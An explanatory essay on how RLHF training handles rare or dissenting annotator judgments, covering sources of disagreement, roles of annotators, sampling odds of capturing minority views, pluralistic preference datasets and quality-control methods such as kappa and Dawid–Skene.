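# How AI systems should handle rare or dissenting human feedback during training

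## How human feedback trains a model, and what a dissenting judgment may mean

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, train them partly on people's judgments of their answers. These people, called annotators, are contractors, crowdworkers and sometimes specialists who rate a model's answer or choose the better of two. They often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes in two public datasets of such judgments. Annotators preferred opposite answers on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and on 24 percent in HelpSteer2, which has three to five. These figures already exclude pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference.

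A dissenting judgment is one that differs from the judgment most annotators gave on the same item. It may be a mistake, the only correct judgment in the set, or the view of people who care about something that the others do not. Developers decide what happens to it when they choose whom to ask, word the question, discard work that looks poor, and combine the remaining judgments.

### From comparisons to a trained model

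A language model first learns from a very large body of writing to predict which words tend to follow which. At that stage it reproduces whatever it found there, including insults and falsehoods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard technique for moving it toward answers that people want. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the earlier model GPT-3.

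The team hired about 40 contractors, after a screening test, and had them write good answers to sample prompts. It trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers that the model had produced for the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into pairwise comparisons, judgments of which of two answers is better. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. Training adjusts that network until the answers annotators preferred score higher than the ones they passed over. It usually uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula in which the chance that one answer is preferred to another depends on the difference between their scores.

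The reward model then replaces the annotators. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Researchers call the language model in this role the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over possible answers to any prompt. The method worked well enough to become standard. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has more than a hundred times as many.

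Annotators never see most of what the finished model will write. Their judgments affect it only through the reward model's score, and each answer gets one score, however many people disagreed about it. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the underlying assumption that annotators are interchangeable and that their conflicting judgments are noisy readings of a shared standard. Where they share no such standard, fitting the reward model still settles their conflict, though nobody has decided how it should be settled. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and adjust the policy on the comparisons themselves, but they still have to turn conflicting judgments into one policy.

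Developers now also use written specifications, documents that state how a model should behave, and let AI judges do much of the comparing. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in constitutional AI, where the specification is called a constitution. A language model receives a prompt, two candidate answers and some of the written principles, and its probability of picking one answer over the other becomes training data for the reward model. This reduces the need for human comparisons. It also moves the disagreement to an earlier stage, because people have to choose the principles and they disagree about those too.

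### Why annotators disagree

Careless work explains only part of the disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even between labelers who understood the task in much the same way and were trying to be consistent, because many pairs of answers were close, with no clear right choice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In that study, leaving out the workers who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model.

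Annotators do often make mistakes, though. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had run or done annotation. The interviewees mostly described errors as honest mistakes, made when people got tired or fell back on shortcuts such as judging the sentiment of a text by its keywords. In their survey *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25 percent of the time across four language tasks. When individual answers are this inconsistent, a single dissenting vote with no explanation is weak evidence of anything.

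Annotators can also disagree when they follow the instructions but the instructions do not settle the case. Harvey and colleagues call this ambiguity, as distinct from impossibility, where the item lacks the information needed to judge it. One prompt that Zhang and colleagues found in HelpSteer2 asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what such a server does, while the other played the part and showed a command prompt. Both are fair readings of the request, so retraining the annotators would not bring them to agree. The remedy is to rewrite the instructions, or to repair or drop the item. Harvey and colleagues also cite research on managers who treated every case of low agreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and declined to pay them, which was unjust and left the faulty task unchanged.

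Their scheme has no obvious place for an annotator who followed the instructions, made no mistake, and knows something the others do not. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) give the example of an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that, combined with the output, would expose someone. Her colleagues do not know of these datasets and see nothing wrong. If everyone works alone and submits only a verdict, her judgment looks merely eccentric. Fazelpour and Fleisher use such cases against the common assumption that disagreement deserves attention only in "subjective" tasks and is noise wherever there is a correct answer. A task can have a correct answer that only a few of the people asked are in a position to see, and medical experts disagree meaningfully when they label clinical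 data.

Annotators may also disagree because their values or tastes differ, and more information need not resolve these disagreements. Some are minor, such as how long an answer should be, while others are deeper. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which annotators' moral values influenced their judgments of offensiveness more than their geographic or cultural background did, and other work linking political and racial attitudes to judgments of toxicity. They warn against predicting an individual's judgment from group membership, since demographic traits often explain little in less socially charged tasks.

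A dissenting judgment may also come from bad faith. Some workers choose whatever labels bring the most pay for the least effort, and the managers Harvey and colleagues interviewed also struggled to keep crowdworkers from handing the task to a language model. But bad faith does not reliably produce dissent. If a project withholds pay from people who deviate from the majority, a worker who has not read the item does best by guessing what the majority will choose.

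How much dissent comes from each cause is less certain than some published figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of divergence into ten kinds and found that more than 75 percent of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an underspecified prompt. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than annotator error. But three of the authors assigned the causes themselves, on 50 examples from each collection, and all ten kinds describe features of the prompts and answers. None covers mistakes by annotators, since the category named "errors" refers to mistakes in the model's answers. The result shows that a sensible reason for disagreeing was usually available, but it doesn't show that the annotators acted on it.

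*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of online comments labelled for toxic reasoning, offers better evidence on this point because the annotators reviewed and classified their own disagreements. At first, they gave identical answers on 34 to 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and marked the cases where they accepted each other's answers as equally right, agreement rose to at least 72 percent on every question. They attributed most of the remaining disagreement to different interpretations of the comment rather than to error. This is one dataset on one kind of task, and the proportions may differ for, say, medical answers.

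### Three views of the annotator's job

How a developer should handle a dissenting judgment depends on the annotator's role as well as the reason for the dissent, and developers seldom state that role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible roles: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension model, annotators stand in for designers who have no time to judge every case themselves, and a good annotator answers as the designers would. A dissenting label is an error if it departs from the designers' view, and they may freely overrule it because its only purpose was to match that view. If only three annotators in a hundred understand the company's policy as its writers meant it, the designers should correct the other 97. Coyne treats InstructGPT as an example of this model. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences,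 and they leaned toward rejecting applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time.

On the evidence model, annotators report on something that doesn't depend on what the designers believe. This may be a fact, such as whether a claim is true, or a community's opinion, such as whether people there find a phrase offensive. A dissenting label is therefore evidence, and designers who ignore it because they disagree with it are being irrational. They can reasonably set it aside when they have better evidence on the same question, such as grounds to think that the annotator could not have known the answer. Even then, they need to be careful when measuring a community's opinion, because a label that differs from the majority's may accurately report what part of the community thinks, and deleting it makes the measurement inaccurate. Coyne's example of the evidence model is the 2022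 work of Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

The authority model rests on who the annotators are, not on whether they are right. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. They can settle a question that has no correct answer, provided that they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by them. A lone annotator has no such authority, so her dissenting label is weighed under a fair procedure and can lose without being mistaken. Designers may not overrule the outcome because they dislike it, although Coyne allows some limits, such as requiring a judgment about harmfulness to be a reasonable view of harmfulness and not of something else.

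One objection is that any authority belongs to the designers, because they hire the annotators, write the questions and choose the rule for counting the answers. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies that then supervise them, and that a company could likewise bind itself and stay at arm's length. The comparison holds only if the company keeps that distance, and he concedes that consent to such an arrangement is seldom explicit.

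The roles call for quite different projects, as Coyne works out:

| Role | Whom to choose | A fitting question | How to check the work | How to combine it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which answer best fits company policy? | Designers' own reference labels; agreement between annotators | One verdict per item is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | Given what you know, is this true? | Agreement between annotators | One verdict per item is usually enough |
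| Evidence about a community's views | A representative pool, or people who read the community well | Would the community find this offensive? | Neither agreement nor reference labels | Keep the share who gave each judgment |
| Authority | A random, representative pool | Should the system be able to produce this? | Neither agreement nor reference labels | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is the usual starting point |

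Many real projects mix features from several rows. If a company wants to learn what the public finds offensive but dismisses annotators who disagree with its staff, it loses the information it is paying for. Coyne calls this self-defeat. He also describes how instructions can cause confusion. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which a conscientious annotator could read as a question about company policy, her own view or the public's view. Coyne suggests that these different readings may partly explain the low agreement rates in the field, in which case some apparent clashes of values come from unclear instructions. The most troubling mixture is a project that screens annotators for agreement with its designers but publicly claims that the annotators had an independent say. The developer then appears to share responsibility for harms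 even though it kept control.

Evidence and authority can support each other. People obey a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are drawn at random from the public. Authority conflicts with extension, however, because selecting people for agreement with the designers destroys the independence that authority depends on.

Coyne mainly recommends that developers split the task into separable dimensions and give human judgments the role that suits each one, instead of running every judgment through one process. An assistant's tone can follow the designers' wishes, because no fact settles it and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. The question of whether the assistant should take a stance on a political controversy calls for authority. Questions of offensiveness call for evidence about the community's views, and questions about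 the correct dose of a medicine call for evidence about facts. Even "helpfulness" should be split, since it covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length.

The proposal needs more computing power, and it leaves open how much each dimension should count when the results are combined in one model. Coyne replies that a single score already contains a hidden weighting. That seems right, but the developer of a split system must still choose the weights, and a minority's judgment that survives within its own dimension can lose its effect if that dimension gets little weight.

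### Two invented cases

Two cases, both invented for illustration, show how differently a minority judgment can bear on training.

**Case A.** A model answers a medical question and recommends a dose. Of 100 annotators, 97 approve the answer. The other three, all nurses, say the dose endangers kidney patients.

**Case B.** A model tells a joke. Of 100 annotators, 80 find it harmless. The other 20, all from one religious community, find it degrading.

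Case A falls under evidence about facts, where agreement between annotators is an accepted check and one verdict per item is usually enough. On a quick reading of the table, the answer therefore passes with 97 percent support. The argument for trusting a count on factual questions goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority becomes more reliable as it grows if each voter is more likely right than wrong and the voters err independently. If 97 people approve a dose because none of them knows how failing kidneys handle the drug, their errors are not independent. Coyne's rule about whom to choose is more useful here than his rule about combining judgments. It says that where a question needs expertise, experts come first and others may not belong in the pool. A developer can apply that rule only after noticing that the question is about kidneys, and in Case A the developer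 learns this from the dissent.

In Coyne's scheme, the judgments in Case B are evidence about a community's views, and the right record is the 80 to 20 split. But it is unclear which community the question was about. One in five of all the annotators objects, while most members of the religious community may object. If the question is instead whether the assistant should tell such jokes at all, authority fits better than evidence, and majority rule is the natural place to start. Coyne notes that outvoted people have the most reason to accept majority rule when they have other chances to be in the majority. A small religious community may never have that chance on jokes about its own religion.

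The dissent in Case B may also reflect knowledge. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, the view in feminist philosophy that people who have faced and resisted a form of oppression together often understand it better than outsiders do. The 20 might recognise in the joke an old slur that the 80 have never come across. But under the same theory, belonging to the group isn't enough to show that someone has this knowledge, because a standpoint is developed through shared reflection and not every member has it.

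Developers can respond to such dissent in two broad ways. Aggregation combines many people's judgments into one result by applying a fixed rule to their verdicts, without considering their reasons. Uptake means examining the reasons for a dissenting judgment, then either changing a label, rule or model in response or giving a reasoned reply.

Majority vote, the simplest form of aggregation, approves both the dose and the joke. Uptake would require someone to check the nurses' claim against dosing guidance and find out what the 20 heard in the joke that the 80 did not. It therefore needs information that most projects never collect. Fazelpour and Fleisher observe that annotation tasks typically have people choose the better output or rate how toxic a post is, and seldom have them explain why. In Case A, such a task would record three votes against the answer but nothing about kidneys.

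## How rare views enter or miss the training data

The nurses in Case A could object only because the developer asked 100 people and three of them were nurses. Most projects ask far fewer people about each answer. If none of them holds a particular view, it will be missing from the votes, and later processing of the votes can't recover it.

### The chance that anyone objects

Suppose that a share p of the population holds a view and that a project picks n annotators at random. Each annotator lacks the view with probability 1 − p, so all n lack it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them holds it is therefore

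1 − (1 − p)^n

If 3 percent of people hold a view, three randomly chosen annotators have an 8.7 percent chance (1 − 0.97³) of including at least one person who holds it. With 100 annotators, the chance rises to 95 percent.

| Share holding the view | 3 annotators | 10 annotators | 30 annotators | 100 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.7% | 26% | 60% | 95% |
| 10% | 27% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
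| 20% | 49% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With three annotators, the developer in Case A would have missed the kidney warning more than 90 percent of the time. In Case B, at least one of three annotators would object to the joke about half the time, but a majority would object only 10 percent of the time.

These figures are best cases. One objection among 100 judgments looks much like a mistake, and a 3 percent view produces three or more objections from 100 annotators only 58 percent of the time. The formula also assumes that everyone who holds the view notices the problem and reports it. If half of the nurses overlook the dose while working through a long queue, the effective share falls to 1.5 percent, and the chance of catching the problem falls to 4.4 percent with three annotators and 78 percent with 100.

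The calculation applies to a single item, and a training set has thousands. A religious sensibility that is relevant to many jokes will appear somewhere in a large dataset even if each joke has only one annotator, and a reward model may learn some of it from those scattered judgments. Knowledge about one drug has far fewer chances to appear because it is relevant to fewer items.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) estimates that capturing a representative spread of beliefs about an item takes dozens, if not hundreds, of annotators. One project it cites collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 examples. On a fixed budget, collecting more judgments per item means labeling fewer items.

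Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, used simulated data to test how many labels it takes to recover a small group's opinion. They simulated 150 annotators labeling 500 items, with the small group disagreeing with everyone else on a fifth of the items and annotators answering carelessly 10 percent of the time on average. When the group made up 30 percent of the annotators, their statistical method needed five labels per item to infer its opinion with 92 percent accuracy. When the group made up 10 percent, the method needed more than 15. Assuming that the group always agreed with the majority would have been right 80 percent of the time, so 92 percent accuracy is a gain of 12 percentage points. Ivey and colleagues advise projects to get enough labels from each group instead of just buying more labels overall. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) also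 found that selecting annotators deliberately represented minority opinions better and with fewer labels, provided the pool of annotators was large.

### Who is in the pool

In the formula, p is the share of people in the recruitment pool who hold the view, which may differ from their share of the public. If recruitment excludes all of them, p is zero, and adding more annotators from the same pool will not bring the view into the data.

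In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) set out to gather feedback from a wider range of people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through an online crowdwork platform. Participants first described their backgrounds, their values and how they wanted a language model to behave. They then had conversations with models, some about any subject they liked, others about personal values and others about a controversial topic. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset covers 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it.

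The researchers recruited about 300 people each in Britain and the United States, matching the samples to census figures on age, sex and ethnicity. Elsewhere they set quotas so that no region dominated. Even so, the participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English. Participants wrote their own opening messages, so the dataset covers many topics but has only one annotator per prompt.

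Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to test how much the choice of annotators matters. They had panels drawn from the British and American samples pick their favourite model, then checked how well that model suited the other participants. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model with poor average ratings. In the American data, the models picked by panels of 100 men suited the population less well than those picked by panels of 100 drawn from everyone. The models picked by panels of 100 white participants had a higher average rating across the whole population than those picked by representative panels, but left non-white participants worse off. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the all-white panel. The panels chose among finished models, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be if they had supplied training data.

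### Which answers annotators can choose from

Recruiting someone with an uncommon preference achieves little if none of the answers they can choose from matches it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model produces four secular replies, people who wanted a religious one can only choose among those, and the dataset records a preference for secular comfort.

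To see how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests from a set of 60 and chose among four answers to each. Three answers reflected the two ends and the middle of a dimension of human values, and the fourth was a standard answer from Meta's Llama model. The main analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from emphasizing economic and physical security to emphasizing self-expression. People within every country differed widely on both.

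The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all of the answers leaned toward secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41 percent of the participants' preference scores. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four answers from the same model included a traditional one. Raising the models' randomness setting did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values.

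This sameness also limits what a model can learn. The researchers used an AI judge to simulate an annotator who consistently prefers answers closer to a given set of values, such as traditional ones. The judge chose among answers to PRISM's prompts, and the researchers trained models on its choices. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the trained models beat their untrained versions only about half the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. When one model had instead written all four answers together, under an instruction to represent diverse values, the trained models won about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Zhang, Milli and colleagues call this way of producing answers negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The same AI judge labelled the training data and scored the results, so the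 experiment isolates the effect of the candidate answers but does not measure whether people would be more satisfied.

The researchers used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and annotators explained their choices in 44 percent of comparisons. About three times in four, ten annotators would still miss a view held by 3 percent of people.

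An instruction to represent diverse values should help more in Case B than in Case A. In Case B, it might lead the model to produce a joke that does not target the religious community, which the 20 objectors could then prefer. It gives the model no particular reason to vary the drug dose in Case A. If every candidate answer recommends the same dose, the nurses have to favour an answer they consider dangerous.

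### What the question lets people say

Asking people to choose the best answer also hides whether they found the others acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The date 1957 refers to the independence of the Federation of Malaya, and 1963 refers to the formation of Malaysia, which brought in Sabah and Sarawak. Someone may accept both dates, but a forced choice records one as the winner.

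Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not and to explain why. Three participants judged the answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79 percent of the prompts, two or more answers were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. The researchers argue that a forced choice would have produced a single winner and made opinion appear to have converged.

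The 79 percent figure is weaker evidence of shared views than it appears. Participants accepted 65 percent of all the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The written explanations are better evidence, because in the examples the researchers present, people gave coherent reasons for accepting answers that came second. No comparison group made forced choices, so the study does not show how much information such choices would have lost. It does show that these participants often found more than one answer acceptable, as they did in 70 percent of their judgments.

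Separate ratings also have a drawback. In about a quarter of the judgments, participants accepted all three answers, so a reward model could not learn from those judgments which answer was better. A scale can record finer differences, and PRISM's slider also lets people show how strongly they prefer an answer. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on five-point ratings reduced toxic output about 22 percent more than models trained on the same ratings converted to agree or disagree. They did not test whether the finer scale preserved minority views.

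A forced choice can also record a preference that nobody holds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on survey research into "non-attitudes", the answers people give to questions on which they have no stable opinion. These answers change from one occasion to the next and do not predict behaviour. The risk is greater for open-ended and value-laden comparisons, where rare views are also most likely to matter. Letting annotators answer "both", "neither" or "no opinion", and asking for a short reason, would help with both problems. In Case A, the nurses could answer "neither" to show that they object to every dose on offer, and then explain why.

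### Deciding which human judgments to buy

Where AI judges label most comparisons, the developer still has to choose which ones people should label. A model can read a profile of a person and predict which of two answers that person would prefer, but it predicts some people's preferences better than others'. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, propose a way to spend a limited number of human labels where these predictions are likely to be worst. They call it Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), and it works as follows:

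1. A base model estimates, for each person and each pair of answers, the probability b that the person prefers the first answer.
2. Several other models make the same estimate. Their average, r, stands in for the unknown truth.
3. WAPA calculates the expected squared error of the base model's estimate, s = r(1 − b)² + (1 − r)b². If the base model gives 0.9 and the others average 0.3, s is 0.57. If they also average 0.9, s is only 0.09.
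4. Each person receives a utility score U, equal to one minus the average remaining error across their comparisons. A low score means that the labels represent that person badly.
5. WAPA estimates how much welfare a human label would add. The gain is roughly (s/M) × w × (U + ε)^(ρ − 1), where M is the number of comparisons per person, w is the weight that the developer gives the person, and ε is a fixed positive constant. A setting of ρ below 1 favours people with low scores.
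6. It selects the comparison with the largest gain, counts its error as zero, updates that person's score and repeats until the budget runs out. The policy then trains on the human labels together with the base model's estimates for all remaining comparisons.

The choice of ρ can matter a lot in step 5. In their main experiment, Ding and colleagues set ρ to −5 and ε to 0.5, so the same reduction in error counts about 1.6 times as much for someone with a score of 0.75 as for someone with a score of 0.85.

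With human labels for 20 percent of comparisons, policies trained with WAPA's selection recovered 75 to 86 percent of the gap between policies trained entirely on AI labels and those trained entirely on true labels, measured by how well they predicted people's preferences. The strongest competing method recovered 50 to 59 percent. However, the absolute difference between the two methods was only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points, because the whole gap was small.

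This experiment used synthetic profiles with synthetic preferences instead of buying human labels, and the researchers revealed the stored answers as though they had just collected them. The 75 to 86 percent result comes from a setting that favoured poorly represented profiles and also gave double weight to a randomly chosen tenth of the profiles. In a small additional test, 13 human raters ranked WAPA's answers above those from random selection, but they were judging what would suit a written profile, not what they wanted themselves.

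WAPA also relies on disagreement between models to find their mistakes. Suppose that in Case B the base model and all the others predict with 95 percent confidence that a member of the religious community will prefer the joke to a neutral reply. The estimated error is about 0.05, so WAPA will probably use its budget elsewhere. If the person prefers the neutral reply, the true error is 0.90. Such shared errors are a realistic concern. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found, on three English-language tasks, that giving AI judges demographic information improved their match with groups they already favoured and worsened it for the rest. The study warns against using such prompts instead of recruiting people from the groups concerned.

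### The cost of oversampling, and what membership shows

The direct way for a project to hear from a small group is to recruit more of its members than a random sample would contain. A random sample needs about 333 people to include ten members of a group that makes up 3 percent of the population, while targeted recruitment needs only those ten, if the project can find them.

Oversampling makes estimates for the whole population less precise. If nurses are 3 percent of the population but 30 of 100 annotators, the developer can correct the overall result by giving each nurse's judgment less weight. By a standard survey formula, the corrected sample is then about as informative about the whole population as 74 people chosen at random. That loss of precision is modest for ten times as many nurses, but it grows as the project oversamples more groups. Developers need the correction when they use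 annotators to estimate public opinion, but not when they use them to find dangerous doses, because one well-founded warning is enough. If annotators have authority to decide a question, leaving out the correction gives some people more votes than others.

Giving extra weight to one group can also harm other people who are badly represented. When Ding and colleagues doubled the weight of their chosen tenth without also favouring people with low scores, over a third of WAPA's budget went to that tenth. The accuracy of the group's labels rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, but accuracy fell for the population on average and for the worst-represented people. Also favouring people with low scores reduced these losses. After training, the choice of priorities mattered much less. In the two regions where the researchers compared four settings, no measure differed by more than 0.13 points for people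 already in the training data. Most of the benefit in those tests seems to have come from finding labels that the AI had got wrong.

A more basic objection to group quotas is that members of a group don't all hold the view attributed to it. Ali and colleagues collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany and found average differences between groups. Men, for example, rated answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. But agreement within each group was low. The groups scored between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A few women therefore cannot represent women in general.

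Studies that try to predict individual judgments from demographic traits give mixed results. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that combinations of traits explained a substantial part of the variation between annotators, although earlier work using one trait at a time had found no improvement. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) may explain such gains. Its models' predictions improved mainly for annotators with a unique combination of traits, which suggests that the models had learned to recognise individuals rather than patterns that carry over to new people with similar traits.

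The objection rules out inferring a group's views from its members' traits, but there is still good reason to recruit from the group. If half of all nurses would notice the danger in Case A, a group of five has a 97 percent chance of including at least one who would. If only one nurse in ten would notice it, the chance falls to 41 percent, and the developer would do better to look for people who have worked with kidney patients. In Case B, the developer could recruit more people from the religious community, but it would have to record each person's view of the joke, including the views of those who find it harmless.

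## Telling dissent from error

In Case A, recruiting nurses adds three "unsafe" votes to the data, but the developer may still discard them as mistakes before training. Most projects check their annotators' work, since some of it is careless. The usual checks compare each annotator's answers with those of the other annotators or the designers. An annotator who is right when nearly everyone else is wrong can fail both checks.

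### Agreement scores and gold answers

The simplest check is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Two people labelling at random will sometimes match, so statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for chance. If A is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Cohen's kappa uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa calculates the agreement expected by chance, C, from how often each of the two annotators uses each label, while alpha uses the label frequencies of all annotators together.

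Suppose two annotators judge 100 medical answers. One has no clinical training and marks five obviously dangerous answers as unsafe. The other, a nurse, marks the same five and five more that endanger kidney patients. They agree on 95 answers. Chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, so kappa is 0.64. If a second untrained annotator replaced the nurse and marked only the five obvious answers, kappa would be 1, so the nurse would look less reliable because she knew more.

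*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) argues that high agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Two people who make the same mistake agree with each other, and two people who are always wrong on yes-or-no questions agree perfectly. The paper also describes the usual cutoffs for acceptable agreement as rather arbitrary.

Some projects discard disputed items instead of annotators. The original release of HelpSteer2, one of the two preference datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, left out samples with high disagreement, so anyone training on it would have had no sign of those disputes.

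A second check uses "gold" answers. The designers label some items themselves, mix them in with the rest, and drop annotators who miss too many. This suits what Coyne calls the extension role, in which annotators are supposed to judge as the designers would. On factual questions, the check is only as reliable as the designers' knowledge of the subject. If they wrote "safe" as the gold answer in Case A, the three nurses would fail and the other 97 annotators would pass, whereas a kidney specialist's gold answer would reverse the results.

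Gold tests also give only a rough estimate of a person's accuracy. Someone who gets 80 of 100 gold items right could have a true accuracy of about 71 to 87 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. A cutoff of 75 percent, like the one OpenAI used when screening applicants for InstructGPT, falls within that range.

### Estimating who is reliable

Gold answers cost money, and for many questions nobody has them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. Their problem was medical records, in which different doctors may note different things about the same patient. The method is still a standard way to combine crowdsourced labels. It works as follows:

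1. Estimate the true label of every item, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these estimates. For each true label, calculate how often the annotator gives each possible answer. Also calculate how common each true label is.
3. Estimate the true labels again, this time taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing much.

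In step 3, the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Here π(k) is the share of items with true label k, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the probability that annotator 1 answers y₁ when the true label is k.

Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which accounting for annotators' error rates overturns a majority vote. Label 1 is true of 20 percent of items and label 2 of the other 80 percent. Two annotators choose label 1 for an item and a third chooses label 2. The first two wrongly choose label 1 for 40 and 30 percent of the items where label 2 is true. The third misses label 1 only 10 percent of the time. Multiplying each label's frequency by the probabilities that the three annotators would make these choices if that label were true gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975 for label 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768 for label 2. The probability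 of label 1 is therefore only 11 percent, although it won the vote.

Dawid–Skene can favor a dissenter's label over the majority's, and it works well when some workers are careless or hostile. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 annotators, two of them adversarial. With five labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4 percent of the true labels, compared with 87.3 percent for majority vote. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, the advantage shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

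A consistent minority is a harder case, because the first estimate of the truth usually comes from the majority. Suppose the annotators in Case B judge 100 jokes. Everyone agrees that 40 are degrading and 40 are harmless. The remaining 20 jokes are about the objectors' religion, and for each one, 80 people answer "harmless" and the 20 objectors answer "degrading". The first round labels 60 jokes harmless. Since the objectors called 20 of those 60 degrading, they get an error rate of 33 percent on harmless jokes, while the other 80 people get an error rate of zero. The next round uses these rates and produces the same labels, so the process stops.

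*CROWDLAB* (2022) describes the usual way to turn these error rates into a quality score, which is to average each annotator's accuracy over the possible true labels. Each objector would score (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83, and everyone else would score 1. A project that removed annotators scoring below 0.9 would remove all 20 objectors and lose their judgments on every other joke as well.

Other methods can treat objectors even more harshly. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) describes an algorithm by Karger that classifies consistently wrong workers as malicious and uses their answers as evidence for the opposite label. It also notes that when annotators share few items, a reliable person can look doubtful just because most of the people she is compared with are unreliable.

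In Case A, the larger problem is the multiplication in step 3, which assumes that annotators err independently. If all 100 are only 60 percent accurate and "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely beforehand, each vote changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, and a result of 97 to 3 puts the odds of "safe" above 10¹⁶ to 1. To reverse that, each of the three nurses would have to be about half a million times as likely to call a dangerous dose unsafe as to call a safe one unsafe. But the 97 lack the same knowledge, so their errors are not independent, as the calculation and Condorcet's jury theorem both require. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) makes the related objection that majority voting treats a person's judgments of different items as unrelated, when they often reflect a consistent point of view.

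### What distinguishes a real minority

A developer can better distinguish dissent from error by asking the same person again. Suppose that 3 percent of annotators can see a danger and always report it, while the others mark an answer "unsafe" by accident 5 percent of the time. If an annotator objects once, there is a 38 percent chance that she saw the danger. If she objects again when shown the same answer a few weeks later, the chance rises to 93 percent, assuming that one slip doesn't make another more likely. Repetition shows that an opinion is stable, but someone who has misunderstood the instructions will also repeat the same answer.

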